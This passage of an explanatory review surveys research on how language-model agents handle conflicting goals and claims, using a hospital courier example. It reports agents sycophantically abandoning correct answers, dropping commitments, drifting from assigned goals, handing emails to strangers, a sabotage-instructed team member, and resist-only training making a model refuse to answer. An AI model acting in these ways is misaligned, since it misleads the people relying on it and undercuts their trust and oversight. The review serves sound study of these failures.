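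*The Troy Moment* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence. It gave coding agents an impossible task, in which a genuine repair conflicts with a test they can't change. In some runs, three agents shared their files and a message board, and they typically checked a colleague's claim themselves before acting on it. Checking helps an agent avoid both accepting false reports and rejecting true ones. It works less well for claims the agent can't verify, such as what the dispatcher would have wanted.

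### Agreeing too soon

When two agents disagree about a fact, the one that is right should persuade the one that is wrong. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) tested how often this happens. They had copies of two models, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B, debate multiple-choice questions in groups of two or three for five rounds. They measured how often the group failed to end in agreement on the right answer, counting only questions on which the agents disagreed at first and at least one was right.

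Pairs of agents failed on 55% to 86% of these questions, and groups of three on 27% to 52%. When a third model judged the debate between a pair, the failure rate fell to between 36% and 46%. Yao and colleagues call these failures "disagreement collapse" and attribute them largely to sycophancy, or excessive agreement. But their measure mixes the two errors, because it also counts debates in which the agent with the right answer kept it and its partner never accepted it.

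A separate measure, how often an agent abandoned a correct answer, correlated closely with a sycophancy score across the different line-ups (r = 0.90). The correlation is probably somewhat inflated, because another language model assigned the sycophancy scores based partly on whether an agent changed its answer to match the others.

Yao and colleagues also wrote prompts for eight levels of agreeableness, from "troublemaker" to "peacemaker". Groups of peacemakers tended to do worst. The best groups usually mixed peacemakers and troublemakers, although a Qwen and Llama pair did best on commonsense questions when both were troublemakers. That pair's accuracy ranged only from about 79% to 82%, and the largest gap between the best and worst combination in any line-up was 5.9 points, so telling an agent to be more or less agreeable doesn't help it much in recognising who is right.

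### Splitting the difference

Agents can also settle a conflict by compromising, which none of the three rules allows for. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) gave teams of four agents exercises that psychologists use with human teams. In one, the team has crashed on the moon and must rank 15 items by how useful they are for survival. One agent, the expert, has NASA's reasoning about every item.

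The teams' rankings had about 79% more error than the expert's own ranking. When Pappu and colleagues told the teams who the expert was, with prompts designed to make the others defer, the rankings had 82% more error. Human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is. In one transcript, the other agents want to move a heating unit up the list. The expert explains that the team is on the sunlit side of the moon and that the spacesuits control temperature. Another agent calls this a valid point, then proposes eighth place as a compromise.

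Teams did worse when non-experts proposed more compromises (r = 0.55 with the size of the shortfall) and when the expert accommodated them more (r = 0.58). So in the same conversations, the non-experts held on to views they should have given up and the expert gave up views it should have kept. These are only correlations, and the agents were small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini.

Pappu and colleagues also tested stronger models on academic questions and report that teams scored 6% to 41% below an imaginary team that always picks the right member for each question. That standard is so high that the shortfall is less damaging than it sounds. On four of the five question sets, teams that knew which member was strongest on each question beat their best single member.

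Compromise does help protect a team against sabotage, because averaging limits the influence of any one member, expert or saboteur. When one agent had instructions to sabotage the team with the worst possible ranking, the result hardly suffered. But averaging suits rankings much better than errands. If X and Y compromised, X would hold the door for two and a half minutes, and the sample might then be late and the trolley might still not be through.

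### Giving way without an argument

Language-model agents also drop commitments when nobody has argued against them. *CooperBench* (2026) had pairs of agents share a programming job. With GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pairs succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as a single agent doing the same work. They failed partly because agents departed from their own commitments and misjudged what their partners would do. In some of the successful runs, the pairs negotiated until their promises were specific enough to verify. For example, a partner can verify "I'll hold the door until 9:45" more easily than "I'll help with the door."

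Agents can sometimes settle who gives way without talking. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026), seven models generated 8,511 conflicts, 98% of them over goals. Five of the models agreed on a solution in the first round more than 90% of the time, while two Llama models did so 71% and 61% of the time. For every model, teams finished sooner on average than they did with a fixed rule for deciding conflicts. Other agents can't persuade an agent that works this way to drop its task, but it can't learn anything from them either. For example, X couldn't have found out about Y's patient without listening to Y.

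### Training against both errors

The most direct attempt to reduce both errors is that of Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*. They had two models answer trivia questions separately and then argue about them. At each turn, the models wrote several alternative replies, following different instructions such as to be accepting or resistant. The result is a tree of possible conversations. Each reply $y$ gets a score:

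$$s(y) = \text{correct}(y) + \sum_{y' \in \text{children}(y)} s(y')$$

A reply earns a point if its answer is right, plus the points of all the replies that follow from it. "I disagree" can therefore score well without containing an answer, if it leads the conversation towards the right one. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring of two replies to the same message. In half of the training examples, the better reply resists a wrong claim, and in the other half it accepts a right one.

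They also trained some models only to resist and others only to accept. For Llama 3.1 70B, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Training | Partner argues for a wrong answer | Partner argues for a right answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 61.5 | 58.0 |
| Accept only | 41.7 | 66.2 | 54.0 |
| Resist only | 50.7 | 13.7 | 32.2 |
| Both | 80.4 | 68.7 | 74.6 |

Training the model only to resist persuasion made it almost impossible to correct. It didn't help this model resist wrong answers, partly because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer questions. Two smaller models did become more resistant. Balanced training improved both resistance to wrong answers and acceptance of corrections. It also stopped the model from backing down when merely asked whether it was sure. That question cut the untrained model's accuracy from 73% to 40%, but the model with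 balanced training stayed at 73%.

Resist-only training still did best on a test in which an adversary argues for misinformation over several rounds. It cut the adversary's success rate from 61% to 15%, while balanced training cut it to 23%. A designer who expected only hostile arguments might prefer resist-only training, but a courier hears mostly honest arguments, so it needs balanced training.

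Balanced training also helped teams by making their accuracy depend much less on which model answered first. Before this training, a team's accuracy was 8.7 points lower when a 70B model answered before a weaker partner than when it answered second, because answering first made the stronger model the first to be influenced.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined what makes a trained model change its answer. They could predict about 96% of its decisions from the probabilities it assigned to its own answer and its partner's. How confident the partner sounded made no significant difference. Relying on plausibility is a good defence against someone who is merely insistent, but it works poorly when the truth is surprising, because the model's estimates depend on its existing knowledge. A courier that reasoned this way might dismiss a real but very unusual emergency.

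The method also needs questions with known answers. If X and Y agree on all the facts but disagree about whether the sample or the trolley matters more, there is no known answer to score their replies against.

### Training through negotiation

In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained a model on conflicts of this kind. They generated 1,100 dilemmas and 25 pairs of roles with opposed goals, such as cutting costs and achieving the highest quality. Two copies of Qwen3-14B took opposing roles and had up to seven rounds to agree on a plan. A second model judged whether they had agreed and scored the plan from 0 to 5 on how much it expanded what everyone involved could know and do. If they failed to agree, the score was zero. Training then made the kinds of dialogue that led to high scores more likely.

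During training, the agreement rate rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds fell from 2.3 to 1.9. In 57% or 63% of comparisons, depending on how the models generated text, another language model rated the trained model's resolutions above the original model's. A model trained for the same values without negotiating won only about 40% of its comparisons with the original. Practice at negotiating therefore seems to add something beyond training on values alone.

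But the scoring does not reward the model for holding firm. A refusal that ends in deadlock earns zero, even when it is well justified, so the model can only learn to reach better agreements. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that faster agreement may be a sign of premature compromise. In one of their dilemmas, a client tells a therapist about a serious crime for which someone else is in prison. The trained model recommends guiding the client to confess voluntarily, which would satisfy both confidentiality and justice. Its response presents this as ensuring the innocent person's release, but the client may refuse, and the therapist would then face the original conflict again.

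A hospital that wanted to train couriers this way would need some cases where the right outcome is no agreement. It could reward X for stopping when Y has a bleeding patient and for driving on when Y has an armchair. Someone would first have to label the cases, which requires the same judgements about priority as ranking a list of goals.

### Which rule the models resemble

Of the three rules, the helpful agent's is closest to the behaviour in these experiments. The newer trading models kept an emphatically stated goal when people argued openly against it. The agents that handed over emails did what strangers asked as long as they noticed nothing wrong. A helpful agent would behave in both ways if it recognised only obvious conflicts. Its designers could improve it by making it better at noticing when a request would harm its owner, without making it more stubborn.

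The resemblance is far from complete. Models that followed a user's message over the system prompt acted more like the courier that always obeys the latest request. There is also little evidence that models reassess in the full sense. The trading and debate experiments didn't test whether a model would stop for a vital request but not for a trivial one.

The comparison also has a more basic problem, because these models have no explicit list of goals. That alone doesn't rule it out, since Cohen and Levesque meant their logic to describe an agent from the outside. But the logic requires an agent's goals to be consistent, and a model's behaviour often isn't. In one version of the trading game, the system prompt told the models to favour low emissions for a while and then return to profit. After taking over from GPT-4o-mini, most models recognised when to switch and put new money into profitable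 stocks, but they didn't sell the low-emission stocks already in the fund. On Khan and Lespérance's prioritised list, one goal would have been active and the other inactive, but the models behaved as if both were partly active.

Without a list, it is also hard to tell persuasion from misunderstanding. GPT-5-mini strayed from its goal under one version of the prompt, but stopped when Menon and colleagues spelled out that its budget included stocks it already held. The first prompt had left the task unclear, so the model had misunderstood the task rather than been talked out of it. A model that copies its predecessor's drift isn't adopting a goal in the usual sense either, because nobody has asked it to.

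A designer could keep the list of X's goals in a separate program outside the model. Before dropping a delivery from the list, the model would have to record which request was replacing it and why. The recorded reason might not be the real one, but the hospital could check whether there had been a patient, and could see how often X dropped a delivery after a long conversation that added no new facts.
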